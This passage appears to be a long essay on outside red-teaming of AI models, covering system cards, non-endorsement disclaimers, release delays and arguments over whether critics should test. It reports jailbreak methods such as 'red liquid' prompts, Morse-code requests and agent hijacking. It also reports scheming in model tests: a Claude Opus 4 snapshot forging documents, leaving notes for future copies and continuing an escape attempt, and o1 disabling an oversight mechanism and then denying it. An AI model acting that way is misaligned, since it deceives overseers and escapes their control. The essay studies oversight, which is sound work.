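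OpenAI then tested the program on human recordings, on its other approved voices, and on clips in which the model had copied someone. The program caught every meaningful deviation. About one in 25 of its alarms in English was false, and about one in 20 in other languages. OpenAI acknowledged that the program might cut off more conversations than necessary when people weren't speaking English. The model could still slip into another voice, and OpenAI relied on the program to end the conversation when it did. The company judged the remaining risk to be minimal, based on its own tests.

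### Pictures that got past the filters

The "visual synonyms" that testers used against DALL·E took more work to fix. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) gives the example of asking for "red liquid" instead of blood. A filter that checks only the request misses this, so OpenAI needed another filter for the finished picture.

OpenAI's first attempt at that filter also depended too much on the wording of prompts. To train it, OpenAI needed thousands of pictures labelled as acceptable or sexual, and it took the labels from a program that had judged the prompts. But a suspicious prompt can produce a harmless picture, so many labels were wrong. OpenAI corrected them with the help of a Microsoft tool that examines images.

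The filter still missed pictures in which only a small area was offensive. To train it to detect these, OpenAI pasted sexual images over a fifth of the area of harmless pictures. The company also made a set with harmless patches, so that the filter wouldn't just learn to detect pasting. The final version also examined three sections of each picture separately. On 64 especially difficult images, the first version had caught one and the final version caught 50. False alarms on another test set fell from 22.3% to 10.4%.

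OpenAI kept its other defences, including filters on requests, lists of blocked words, and refusals by ChatGPT, which writes the prompts that DALL·E 3 receives. Testers had also found that the system sometimes drew public figures even when the request didn't name them. An early trial with users showed the same thing, and OpenAI extended its blocklist and added a filter for such pictures.

For GPT-4, OpenAI put some of the testers' prompts directly into training. A second copy of GPT-4 graded each answer on a multiple-choice form, with options such as polite refusal, evasive refusal, and harmful content. OpenAI rewarded the model for refusing dangerous requests and for answering harmless ones. The launch version responded to forbidden requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. That reduction can't be attributed to the testers' prompts alone, because OpenAI also used prompts from customers and prompts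 written by its models.

Some findings end up as a published warning. Shane Jones, a software engineer, publicly showed that GPT-4 sometimes let users create pictures with Morse code requests that it refused in English. In its GPT-4 system card, OpenAI thanked him and said it was researching how to make refusals more consistent.

A developer may also know of a better fix and choose not to use it. DALL·E 3 tended to draw people as white, female and young unless the prompt said otherwise, so OpenAI tried several ways of having ChatGPT add more varied descriptions. On OpenAI's test of how well each version did this, the original scored 60.8 and the best alternative 77.1. OpenAI launched a version that scored 64.0 because the better ones needed a second model to rewrite each prompt, which made the product slower and more complicated. That may have been a sensible compromise, but a tester who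 had complained about the bias would have had no say in the decision.

### What the executives weigh

Sometimes a developer commits to a limit on risk. When OpenAI released GPT-4o, it had a rule that it could deploy a model only if the model's risk, after safeguards, was rated "medium" or lower on a four-step scale. An outside tester's finding could in principle raise a model's rating above that limit and block its release. But OpenAI assigned the ratings itself, and a model within the limit could still have many faults.

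Below such a limit, the decision is largely a matter of judgement. OpenAI described the launch of GPT-4 as a balance between reducing risk, allowing good uses, and learning from how people used the model. An expert on disinformation can say a lot about reducing risk but has no special authority on how to weigh it against the other two aims.

Competition also affects the release decision. Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, said of DALL·E 2 that some of the company's researchers were eager to release it because others were catching up. He also gave a better reason for an early, limited release, which was that much about real use is unpredictable.

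### The advice on DALL·E 2

Brundage was speaking to Vox, whose article *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) described the testing. OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to test DALL·E 2 in February 2022. One of their main suggestions was to give it only to trusted users at first, and OpenAI did so. About 400 people, including employees, board members, academics and artists, could initially use the system, but not commercially. OpenAI had been less cautious with its earlier text model GPT-3, which it gave to selected companies for commercial use while scholars were still studying its bias.

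According to a WIRED article excerpted by Machine Learning Times, some of the researchers found DALL·E 2's pictures of people too biased for the public and wanted OpenAI to go further. WIRED spoke to about half of the group and reported that several had recommended releasing the system without the ability to generate faces.

OpenAI chose a milder restriction. It let early users make realistic pictures that included faces, but asked them not to share these pictures and to report problematic ones while it worked on the bias (Jang, 2022, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*). By then users had created over three million images of all kinds, and OpenAI was about to admit up to 1,000 new users a week. The company said its systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that people downloaded or shared publicly, and that reviewers confirmed about 30% of those as violations.

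OpenAI lifted the restriction later in 2022, telling users that they could share realistic faces of people who don't exist, as reported in Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People*. OpenAI credited two new safeguards against deceptive images. Its *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes how the system had begun to reject uploaded photographs with realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures. These are good protections against faked pictures of politicians, but they don't stop a system from drawing every lawyer as a white man. OpenAI made a separate change to make the people in its images more varied.

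So the researchers got the limited launch they had asked for. Those who wanted no faces got only a temporary limit on sharing them.

### The forecasters who studied GPT-4's launch

In addition to red teamers, OpenAI consulted forecasters about the launch of GPT-4. The company was worried that the launch might speed up a race between developers, in which safety standards would fall and powerful systems would arrive sooner. It recruited people with good records in prediction contests and asked them how changes to the timing, publicity or commercial terms of the launch would affect measurable signs of such a race.

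Forecasters recruited by OpenAI predicted that delaying GPT-4 by a further six months would reduce the risk of its launch accelerating a race among AI developers. They also expected a quieter publicity strategy than the one for GPT-3 to help. OpenAI published these predictions in the system card that accompanied GPT-4's launch in March 2023.

OpenAI said it had already spent six months preparing GPT-4, partly out of concern about racing. On publicity, it replied that recent launches had shown that keeping quiet has limited effect, especially when a product offers new, easy-to-use abilities. It didn't name those launches, but ChatGPT, which it had released as a modest "research preview" in November 2022, is an obvious candidate. OpenAI also called its forecasting method experimental, and it gave no specific reason for not waiting another six months.

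The forecasters predicted that a delay would reduce racing, which is not the same as recommending one, so OpenAI did not exactly reject their advice. A forecaster could have made that prediction and still opposed a delay because people would have had to wait too long for GPT-4's benefits. The forecasters may also have been wrong, and we cannot observe what would have happened if OpenAI had waited until September. But the system card shows that OpenAI had a forecast in favour of waiting and launched anyway.

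### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Apollo Research gave much blunter advice in 2025, after Anthropic hired it to examine an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 for deception and sabotage. Apollo found that the snapshot schemed against its developers far more readily than any model Apollo had studied before. In some tests, the snapshot forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself, or tried to write self-spreading worms. It sometimes kept up its lies when questioned afterwards.

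Apollo didn't think the snapshot was capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. It still advised "against deploying this model either internally or externally."

Anthropic published the advice in its system card and largely agreed with the findings, which matched what its own staff had seen. It attributed them mostly to the model being much too willing to obey harmful instructions in its system prompt (the standing instructions a customer gives before a conversation begins), a known fault that Anthropic had not yet fixed in that snapshot. Most of Apollo's tests used a system prompt that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and none used an ordinary one asking for a helpful and honest assistant. Anthropic also thought some of the scenarios looked artificial, but it called the increase since its previous model "highly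 concerning".

Anthropic then released Opus 4 in May 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo had advised against deploying an early snapshot of the model. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it, so the release does not show that Anthropic overruled Apollo.

Anthropic's defence is weaker on the retest, because the company had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It believed the problem had shrunk to roughly the level of other released models because of tests it ran itself on similar scenarios. A related fault also remained in the final model, which would generally continue an escape from Anthropic's servers if it believed it had already begun one. Anthropic had added measures against this only very late in training, and said its security was good enough to stop a real attempt.

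Readers know that an independent organisation found the problem, but they have only the developer's word that the fix worked. A second round of tests by Apollo would have given them much better evidence.

### Whether outsiders have delayed a release

None of the older exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied led a company to withhold a model. More recent evidence suggests that outside testing has delayed at least one release, although the best of that evidence involves a government with its own reasons for caution.

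DALL·E 2 is an early partial exception, because testers' advice helped keep it from the general public for months. The clearest case is GPT-5.6. On 26 June 2026, OpenAI said it was postponing the full launch at the US government's request. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* that only about 20 partners had access and that the government had approved each by name. CAISI, the government's testing centre, ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer its questions. By 8 July, OpenAI had clearance for a wide release.

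Outsiders caused this delay, but it is less clear that a test result did. In *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, Kundu (2026) traces the request for the delay to two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy. Officials reportedly wanted intelligence agencies to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. Kundu doesn't mention any dangerous finding that prompted the request. The delay allowed time for testing and apparently ended because the results were good enough.

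OpenAI also had some choice. An executive order that month had set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers could give the government up to 30 days with a new model before its release to trusted partners. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers," according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. But a company may not feel very free to refuse a White House request, even under a voluntary arrangement.

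Two weeks earlier, on 12 June, the government had used a compulsory power to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone. The models were already public, so this was a withdrawal rather than a delayed release.

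Before the launch, the US government, the British institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic believed that the order resulted from a single narrower jailbreak that somebody had shown to the government. If so, a finding from outside the invited testing caused a leading model to be withdrawn from the market.

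Anthropic thought the finding was trivial. In the longer text published in IT-Online's *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (2026), the company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that the government had given the company only verbal evidence.

The government allowed some trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and it lifted the controls by 1 July. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the government never explained the controls, and that they came after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Given this political dispute and the lack of public reasons, outsiders cannot tell how much the jailbreak mattered.

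The government's 30-day review of GPT-6 Astra is harder to classify, because it delayed the launch only if OpenAI would otherwise have been ready sooner.

Developers have also delayed models on their own initiative. OpenAI spent six months preparing GPT-4. In November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model so that researchers could develop new protections. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, might extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January. Outside findings may influence such decisions, but the company sets the length of the delay and can end it early, so these cases don't show that outsiders can stop a release.

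The public record probably misses some cases. A developer that postpones a launch by a week to fix something a tester found has little reason to announce the delay, particularly if it never announced the original date. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Any of these assessments could have changed a release without the public hearing about it.

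The record has since become harder to check. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The government finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the framework, outsiders can't tell what result would lead the government to ask for another delay.

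## Why taking part is not an endorsement

OpenAI alone decided to release GPT-4. In the system card's acknowledgements, it thanked the outside red teamers for testing early models and informing its risk assessments, but added that "Participation in this red teaming process is not an endorsement" of its deployment plans or policies. It then listed 41 people by name.

### What the statement covers

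The GPT-4 system card does not define "deployment plans" or "policies". "Deployment plans" most naturally means the choice of whether, when and in what form to release the model. A tester on the list might have preferred a later launch, or one limited to a few trusted customers. "Policies" is broader and could mean the rules on what customers may do with GPT-4, the requests OpenAI trains it to refuse, or how the company treats its testers.

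The list includes Nathan Labenz, the tester who took his concerns to a board member. He roughly agreed with the deployment plan but objected to how little OpenAI told its testers, which is a disagreement about policy. OpenAI still thanked him in the card, without distinguishing him from the other 40 people listed.

The statement doesn't mean that anyone opposed the launch, either. It would still be true if all 41 testers had supported the launch.

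It is less clear whether the testers agreed with the system card itself. The non-endorsement statement mentions only plans and policies, and OpenAI says the testers "informed" the card, which a reader could take to mean that they accepted its account of their findings. OpenAI also thanks 14 people for comments on drafts, only one of whom is listed as a tester. Other testers may have read a draft too, but nothing in the card shows that the group checked how OpenAI had described its work.

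The statement doesn't literally apply to those 14 readers, because commenting on a draft isn't red teaming, but it would be strange to conclude that they endorsed the launch. OpenAI was probably thinking of the people whose role the public was most likely to misunderstand.

The list also includes no organisations. The Alignment Research Center isn't on it, but OpenAI describes the centre's tests elsewhere in the card as part of its expert red teaming, so the statement presumably applies to the centre's work too.

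A reader can easily miss the statement. OpenAI says on page 42, the card's second page, that it engaged more than 50 experts, but the statement is on page 70, the last page before the references. Someone who read only the introduction would learn that many experts had helped, but not that their help implied no approval. The placement needn't be deliberate, since acknowledgements usually go at the end. OpenAI did put a related warning in a footnote on page 45, saying it was looking for clearer terms than "red team", partly "to avoid false assurances".

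The two pages also give different numbers. OpenAI may have counted both the 41 testers and the 14 draft readers as experts, which comes to 54 different people, or some testers may have asked OpenAI not to name them.

### How OpenAI has used the statement since

OpenAI repeated the statement in *GPT-4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023), the credits for the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. It used the same sentence for DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o, and changed it slightly in the *o1 System Card* (2024).

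| Release | What is "not an endorsement" | Individuals named | Organisations named |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Participation in "this red teaming process" | 41 | None |
| GPT-4V (2023) | The same | 25 | None |
| DALL·E 3 (October 2023) | The same | 16 | None |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | The same | 97 | METR, Apollo Research, Virtue AI |
| o1 (December 2024) | Participation in "the testing process" | 45 | Apollo Research, Faculty, Gray Swan AI, Haize Labs, METR, Virtue AI |

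The new wording for o1 suits the longer list of organisations. METR and Apollo Research run prepared tests, so much of their work is closer to third-party evaluation than to red teaming. A pedantic reader could have argued that the older sentence didn't apply to that work. OpenAI doesn't say whether this is why it changed the wording.

One tester appears on four of the five lists. Taking part repeatedly is slightly better evidence of approval than taking part once, because someone appalled by how OpenAI handled one release might decline to help with the next. But a worried expert could return because the earlier work seemed useful.

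OpenAI presented its testers differently in 2025. The web version of the GPT-5 card has no acknowledgements section, where the non-endorsement statement used to appear. Instead, the card names organisations in the body, next to what they found. The contents list of the GPT-5.5 card, published in April 2026, has no acknowledgements section either, although an unnumbered page of credits might not be listed there.

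Readers may not lose much when a report has no general disclaimer. A developer that doesn't name individual testers isn't borrowing their reputations, and a specific finding can prevent misunderstanding better than a disclaimer. For example, OpenAI reports in the GPT-5 system card that the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got past every layer of protection, which few people would mistake for an endorsement.

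A developer can still use outsiders' work to reassure readers. In the opening summary of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI says it knows, partly from external testing, that Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a fair use of the results, but OpenAI does not remind readers in the summary that testing a model does not mean endorsing its release.

The Astra card also changed after testers had finished. Six days after publishing it, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in all settings. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI had also added appendices on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on its personal agents, called Dots. Someone who tested Astra in August may never have used Dots, and even if they had read and approved the original text, they could not have approved those additions.

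There are no common standards for reports on outside testing, so other developers need not include OpenAI's statement that taking part is not an endorsement. If a card from Anthropic or Google leaves it out, that isn't a sign that the testers approved. Anthropic published Apollo's advice against deploying an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, which is more useful to readers than a disclaimer.

### The reasons for the statement

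OpenAI doesn't explain in these documents why it includes the statement. The documents do contain several facts that would justify it, but other possible reasons are guesses.

OpenAI gave testers a narrower job than judging a launch, so a tester could do everything the company asked without forming an opinion about the release. It asked GPT-4o's testers to explore what the model could do, assess new risks, and try to break safeguards as the company developed them. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI called red teaming "an exploration of capabilities" and said it was not a comprehensive assessment of the risks or of whether the company had dealt with them thoroughly.

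In one of Apollo's tests of o1, for example, Apollo told the model that it managed a city's traffic, that it must put public transport first "at all cost", and that nothing else mattered. Apollo mainly wanted to see whether the model could scheme if pushed hard. In another example, o1 turned off an oversight mechanism and then denied knowing how that had happened. These results are worrying, but anyone deciding whether to release the model also has to consider how often real users would create such situations, how much harm the model could do in them, and what benefits people would lose if it stayed unreleased.

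The documents also show that testers see only part of the evidence. Many had early snapshots, as described above. Apollo couldn't read o1's reasoning, so it asked the model for summaries, and OpenAI warns in the card that these may not have been faithful. DALL·E 3's testers used both ChatGPT and the API, which sometimes had different safeguards and could give different results. For GPT-5, the British institute saw the design of OpenAI's monitoring system and some of its unpublished policies, while a group of 19 biologists had API access for ten days. The two groups would have had very different grounds for an opinion about the same release.

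There is also good evidence that testers had no vote on whether a model was released. In its report to the OECD, OpenAI says that the results of outside testing inform its own review of a model. According to the GPT-5 card, 19 biologists, all with PhDs, spent about 380 hours testing for biological weapons risk and reported 46 potential jailbreaks. OpenAI thought that three of these produced information specific enough to be of practical use in developing a weapon, and said that a program monitoring the model's answers would have blocked all three.

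FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 80 hours attacking the same model. It found several partial weaknesses and a possible way past the monitoring, though the answers it got that way were much worse. OpenAI said it was acting on some of these findings. When OpenAI published the card, it was still patching the British institute's jailbreak, so the institute could not yet have approved the finished repair.

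OpenAI then concluded that the danger from undiscovered jailbreaks was "sufficiently minimized" under its own framework. It argued that such jailbreaks would be hard to find, that it would ban people who kept trying, and that it could quickly fix any that became public. This conclusion may well have been right, but it was OpenAI's, and the testers supplied some of the evidence. The forecasters who studied GPT-4's launch were in a similar position, since OpenAI could publish their predictions and still choose the launch date itself.

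Disagreement among testers is only partly documented. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5 card that its policies may conflict with experts' assessments because experts don't fully agree with one another, particularly about research with both good and harmful uses. In one exercise, people who had or were studying for PhDs tried to get help with biological weapons from GPT-5 and the older o3, and compared the results. They judged GPT-5 safer 60% of the time and o3 safer 40% of the time. These judgements were relative, so someone could rate GPT-5 safer and still think that neither model was safe enough to release.

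Testers can also differ because they look at different risks. Some of DALL·E 3's testers found little danger that it would help anyone make chemical or nuclear weapons, partly because its diagrams were scientifically wrong. Others got round its refusals to make misleading pictures by asking for the style of grainy CCTV footage. A chemist and a disinformation specialist could easily finish such an exercise with opposite views about the launch. OpenAI doesn't report having polled either group, so we can only infer how far testers disagreed about these releases.

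Recruitment is another plausible reason for OpenAI's written promise not to treat participation as approval, but this is entirely inferred. A prominent critic of OpenAI may refuse to help if the public will see taking part as support. The promise makes it easier for such people to join, and OpenAI benefits from their different ideas about what could go wrong.

Confidentiality probably matters too, because a tester who is not allowed to discuss an unreleased model would struggle to explain publicly why its launch was a mistake. OpenAI imposes the secrecy, so it is only fair that OpenAI also correct the false impression this could leave.

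Readers would be worse off if OpenAI had published the same list of experts without the statement. A more cynical reader might say that the statement is easy for OpenAI to make, since the company can mention its many experts at the front of a card and disclaim their support at the back. The placement in the GPT-4 card gives this view some support.

### How much a name reveals about a tester's opinion

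Invented numbers can illustrate how much participation reveals about an expert's views. Suppose a reader knows nothing about those views and assumes a 50% chance that the expert approves of a release. Suppose also that, if the developer invited them to take part in testing, 90% of experts who approve of the release would accept, and so would 80% of those who oppose it.

Imagine inviting 100 experts of each kind. The testers would then be 90 approvers and 80 opponents, so the chance that any one of them approves is

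90 / (90 + 80) ≈ 53%

When the reader learns that the expert took part, the estimated chance that the expert approves changes by only three percentage points, because experts who approve and experts who object were almost equally willing to join.

A favourable verdict that the expert was free to publish or withhold is much stronger evidence of approval than taking part. If 70% of approvers would publish one and 5% of opponents would, perhaps to please a client, the estimated chance that the expert approves becomes 70 / (70 + 5), or about 93%. The table adds two variations.

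| What the reader learns | Approvers who would do this | Opponents who would do this | New estimate of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert took part | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| The expert took part, although most opponents would have refused | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| The expert freely published a favourable verdict | 70% | 5% | 93% |
| The expert was free to publish a favourable verdict and didn't | 30% | 95% | 24% |

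The second row shows what might happen if critics feared that readers would count their names as support. Most critics would stay away, so taking part would become a fairly good sign of approval. A non-endorsement statement that persuades critics to join moves the estimate back towards 53%, so OpenAI's statement becomes more accurate if it helps recruit them.

The last row applies only to testers who are really free to publish. A tester who needs the developer's permission might stay silent for that reason alone, so their silence would be very weak evidence of their opinion. Even a tester who is free to publish may stay silent because they are busy, and the 30% in the table allows for that.

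A longer list of names doesn't strengthen the evidence about each person. A reader using the numbers in the first row should expect about 22 of GPT-4's 41 named testers to have approved of the launch, compared with 20 or 21 before learning that they had taken part.

The true percentages are unknown and surely vary between developers. If nearly every critic of a company boycotted its testing, a reader could infer more from the names on its list than in this example. But the reader would first need some evidence of a boycott.

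### How testers and reviewers describe their role

Testers have also issued their own disclaimers. METR noted some confusion about whether it was an auditor and said nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It described that work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations.

METR gave several reasons not to treat its participation as an endorsement. It had signed NDAs, and had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that its findings would inform the release decisions. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and quoted OpenAI's account of the limits on the GPT-4 tests. METR's account as a tester supports two of the reasons above, because it says that it saw only part of the evidence and had no formal role in the decision.

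METR's disclaimer goes further than OpenAI's, which says that testers didn't endorse GPT-4's launch. METR says its work did not provide "meaningful oversight", so the public also can't assume that an independent organisation had checked the model and would have warned them about anything alarming.

METR wanted outside evaluators to have formal arrangements with developers and firm commitments about access. It said it had neither at the time, but it wasn't arguing against audits. It also hoped that governments, companies or other organisations would use its methods, whether or not it became an evaluator. METR has since had much better access, including to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so its description of the early work shouldn't be applied to all its later work.

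The UK AI Security Institute, which doesn't license models, has said that its evaluations don't aim to designate any system as safe. A clean result proves little, so any tester could say the same, but a government body has a particular reason to. People are used to cars and restaurants passing official inspections, and may assume that a model tested by the state has passed one too.

Outside AI, the closest comparison may be peer review at the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government and the public. Their reports normally name the experts who reviewed a draft, with a standard note that these reviewers were not asked to endorse the conclusions or recommendations and did not see the final draft before its release. Under the same note, the committee that wrote the report and the Academies are responsible for the content.

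Like OpenAI, the Academies thank their critics by name without claiming their support. The Academies' wording is more informative, however. It covers the document's contents, which OpenAI's statement leaves out, and makes clear that the reviewers did not see the final draft. The acknowledgements in the GPT-4 card mention that testers worked on early models, but not whether any of them saw the released version.

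The Academies also appoint people to make sure that the authors have carefully considered the reviewers' comments. OpenAI describes no such independent check for GPT-4, so its list of testers is weaker evidence than a list of Academies reviewers, even for the modest claim that somebody took the criticism seriously.

OpenAI could easily adopt the better wording. Next to the names, it could say which version of the model the testers used, whether they had read the card, and that it had not asked them whether to release the model. For a release with several phases of testing, like GPT-4o, the text would need to differ for each group of testers.

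## Whether a critic of the developer should take part

A company may invite an expert to test its next model even if the expert thinks the company should hold it back. An expert who accepts can help find dangerous flaws, but also gives the company a name to list in its system card. A non-endorsement statement solves only part of this problem, because the company can still tell customers and legislators that it consulted a hundred experts. Feffer and colleagues observed that red teaming was central to both corporate messaging and policy discussions.

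Whether a critic should take part depends partly on what they object to. An expert who worries that a model gives bad medical advice can report the bad answers and may see them fixed. Such fixes do much less for an expert who thinks nobody should be building these models, and they make the launch easier to defend.

### The case against taking part

Gabriel Alfour, who co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture and advises the campaign group ControlAI, makes the most forceful case against taking part in *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations* (2026). He thinks that people worried about human extinction should stop putting money and effort into evaluation organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Most of his argument about organisations also applies to an individual tester.

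Alfour mainly objects to who bears the burden of proof. Leading experts warned in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree about how likely that is and how to prevent it. Alfour concludes that companies should have to prove their research safe before continuing. Under voluntary testing, companies carry on unless an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous, and taxpayers or charities often pay for this work.

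This objection is stronger because rare failures are hard to catch. If a company may launch whenever testers find nothing, the public bears the risk of any failures the testers missed.

Alfour also argues that testing achieves little without laws that force companies to act on the results. He quotes Apollo's published plan, which assumes that regulations will require independent audits and action after a worrying result. He says that no such regulations exist, and that the testing has drawn people and money away from campaigning for them.

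Alfour next objects that testers depend on the companies they test. A company decides who gets access, when, and under what confidentiality terms. He says insiders have told him that they can't publicly oppose AI companies without losing their API access. He adds that staff move between testing organisations and AI companies. METR's chief executive had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and the British institute's chief technology officer had led a team at OpenAI. Testers may find it harder to criticise a company where they have friends or might want a job.

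Finally, he thinks people take evaluators' silence as reassurance. If a well-known safety organisation tests a model and never mentions extinction, the public may conclude that the situation isn't urgent. An individual tester who keeps quiet may give the same impression.

### How well the evidence supports him

Alfour doesn't name the insiders who feared losing access, or say how many there were, so readers can't check that claim. METR has provided better evidence on the record. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which they would keep running without human knowledge or permission.

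METR acknowledged in a note to the report that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that this had affected its judgement. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information.

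These admissions support Alfour's view that access affects what evaluators say, but they describe something milder than a ban on criticism. METR still published its conclusion that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, and the companies had no right to approve the report. METR seems to have left out some lesser criticisms because it depends on access, although readers have to trust its judgement that these were lesser.

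OpenAI removed Nathan Labenz from the GPT-4 red team over his private conversations with outsiders. This shows that a company can easily drop a tester, but it doesn't show that a company punishes public criticism.

Alfour supports the claim about silence only with his own experience. The claim seems plausible, particularly for readers who know little more than a tester's name, but he cites no survey of what people infer.

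He is too sweeping about regulation. A commenter on his essay listed AI laws in the European Union, California, New York, Texas and South Korea. Another said that the EU's code of practice for AI developers requires external evaluation of the most serious risks. But companies choose whether to sign that code. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), Britain's AI minister was still defending voluntary testing in August but declined to rule out a law. So some rules exist, but an outsider who finds something alarming still usually can't rely on a law to stop the release.

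Alfour also wrote that, as far as he knew, external evaluation had never blocked or postponed a model. The delay to GPT-5.6 is at least a partial counterexample, although it isn't clear that a test result caused it.

### What defenders of testing reply

The best-documented argument for taking part is that companies fix flaws that outsiders find. When CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined ChatGPT Agent, it combined ordinary software vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacks an AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problems within one business day of hearing about them. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, says Anthropic has also described concrete security improvements that came from the centre's work.

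ChatGPT Agent was already public, so these repairs protected people who were using it. A critic who declines to test may leave users exposed to a flaw unless another tester finds it. The public therefore loses most from a refusal when the critic has rare knowledge, which is also when the company would benefit most from using the critic's name.

Another reply, made by several people in the discussion of Alfour's essay, is that testers need to develop their methods before legislators can require them. A law requiring tests for dangerous abilities is hard to enforce if nobody knows how to do them, and lawmakers can more easily make an existing practice compulsory than invent a new one. One commenter believed that evaluators had often been instrumental in getting current laws passed, but gave no example.

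The same commenter compared AI with medicines. The United States tightened its drug laws in stages, and in 1962 it gave its regulator much stronger powers to demand proof from manufacturers before a drug went on sale. By the commenter's account, this took both earlier regulation and public outrage over a disaster. That history suggests that evaluators' technical preparation may help shift the burden of proof to developers, but may not be enough alone. Campaigners like Alfour are trying to build public pressure without waiting for a disaster.

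The commenter defended the movement of staff between companies and evaluators, replying that expertise is scarce and that financial regulators also hire from the firms they oversee. Alfour answered that he did not object to a few such hires but was worried about the whole pattern, including the friendships and the dependence on access. An expert with a secure university job and no wish to work for a developer is less exposed to these pressures than a full-time evaluator.

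One commenter who thought Alfour had overstated his case added another argument against testing. Telling non-experts that a model can't cause a catastrophe *yet* may make them complacent, and they might later wish someone had alarmed them instead. But testers who published only frightening results would soon lose credibility. It would be better to publish the reassuring result, stating which version it applies to and how quickly it could go out of date.

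A critic can also test without an invitation. METR lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and it produced three of them with no company involvement, all on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. An uninvited critic avoids lending their name to the company's launch, but normally has to wait until the model is public.

### The artists who opened up Sora

Some testers have accepted an invitation and then objected publicly. On 26 November 2024, artists with early access to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator, let the public use it through a page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest* reports that the group had about 20 members. The artists said OpenAI had offered access to about 300 people.

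*Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024) reproduces the open letter in which the protesters explained themselves to "corporate AI overlords". They had joined as "early testers, red teamers and creative partners" but had come to believe that OpenAI was using them for "art washing", to persuade the world that Sora was good for artists. They complained that hundreds of people were finding bugs and giving feedback without pay for a company that the protesters valued at $150 billion. A few would win a screening of their films, with compensation the protesters considered minimal. OpenAI also had to approve every video before its maker could share it.

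They asked OpenAI to be more open and friendlier to artists, and to support the arts beyond publicity stunts. They also called for fair compensation and encouraged artists to try open-source video tools. They said they didn't object to AI as an artistic tool and added, reasonably, that OpenAI probably wouldn't have invited them if they did.

Visitors made 217 videos in about three hours before OpenAI shut off access for all the artists, according to Quartz. The model itself didn't leak. Goldman (2024) explains in *OpenAI's Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that losing the code and weights would have been far more damaging to OpenAI.

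OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary, and that artists didn't have to give feedback or use the tool. It said it had been glad to offer them free access and would continue to support artists through grants and events. This reasonably answers the complaint about unpaid work, but it doesn't address the rule that OpenAI had to approve every video. OpenAI also said that "hundreds of artists" had shaped Sora's development and helped it prioritise safeguards, which meant citing the number of testers in its favour while answering testers who objected to serving as publicity.

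The protesters didn't speak for everyone. André Allen Anjos, a musician with early access who didn't join them, said most of the artists were excited to be involved, according to Tech.co's *Artists Leak OpenAI Sora Model in Protest at “Unpaid Labor”*. But his non-disclosure agreement limited what he could say, and similar agreements may have kept others quiet.

The leak brought the protesters international press coverage, but they lost their access and risked legal trouble. They might have avoided some of the conflict by asking at the start whether OpenAI wanted critics or promoters. The programme seems to have mixed the two roles, and a rule requiring approval of every video suits promotion much better than criticism.

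### Aviv Ovadya's "violet teaming"

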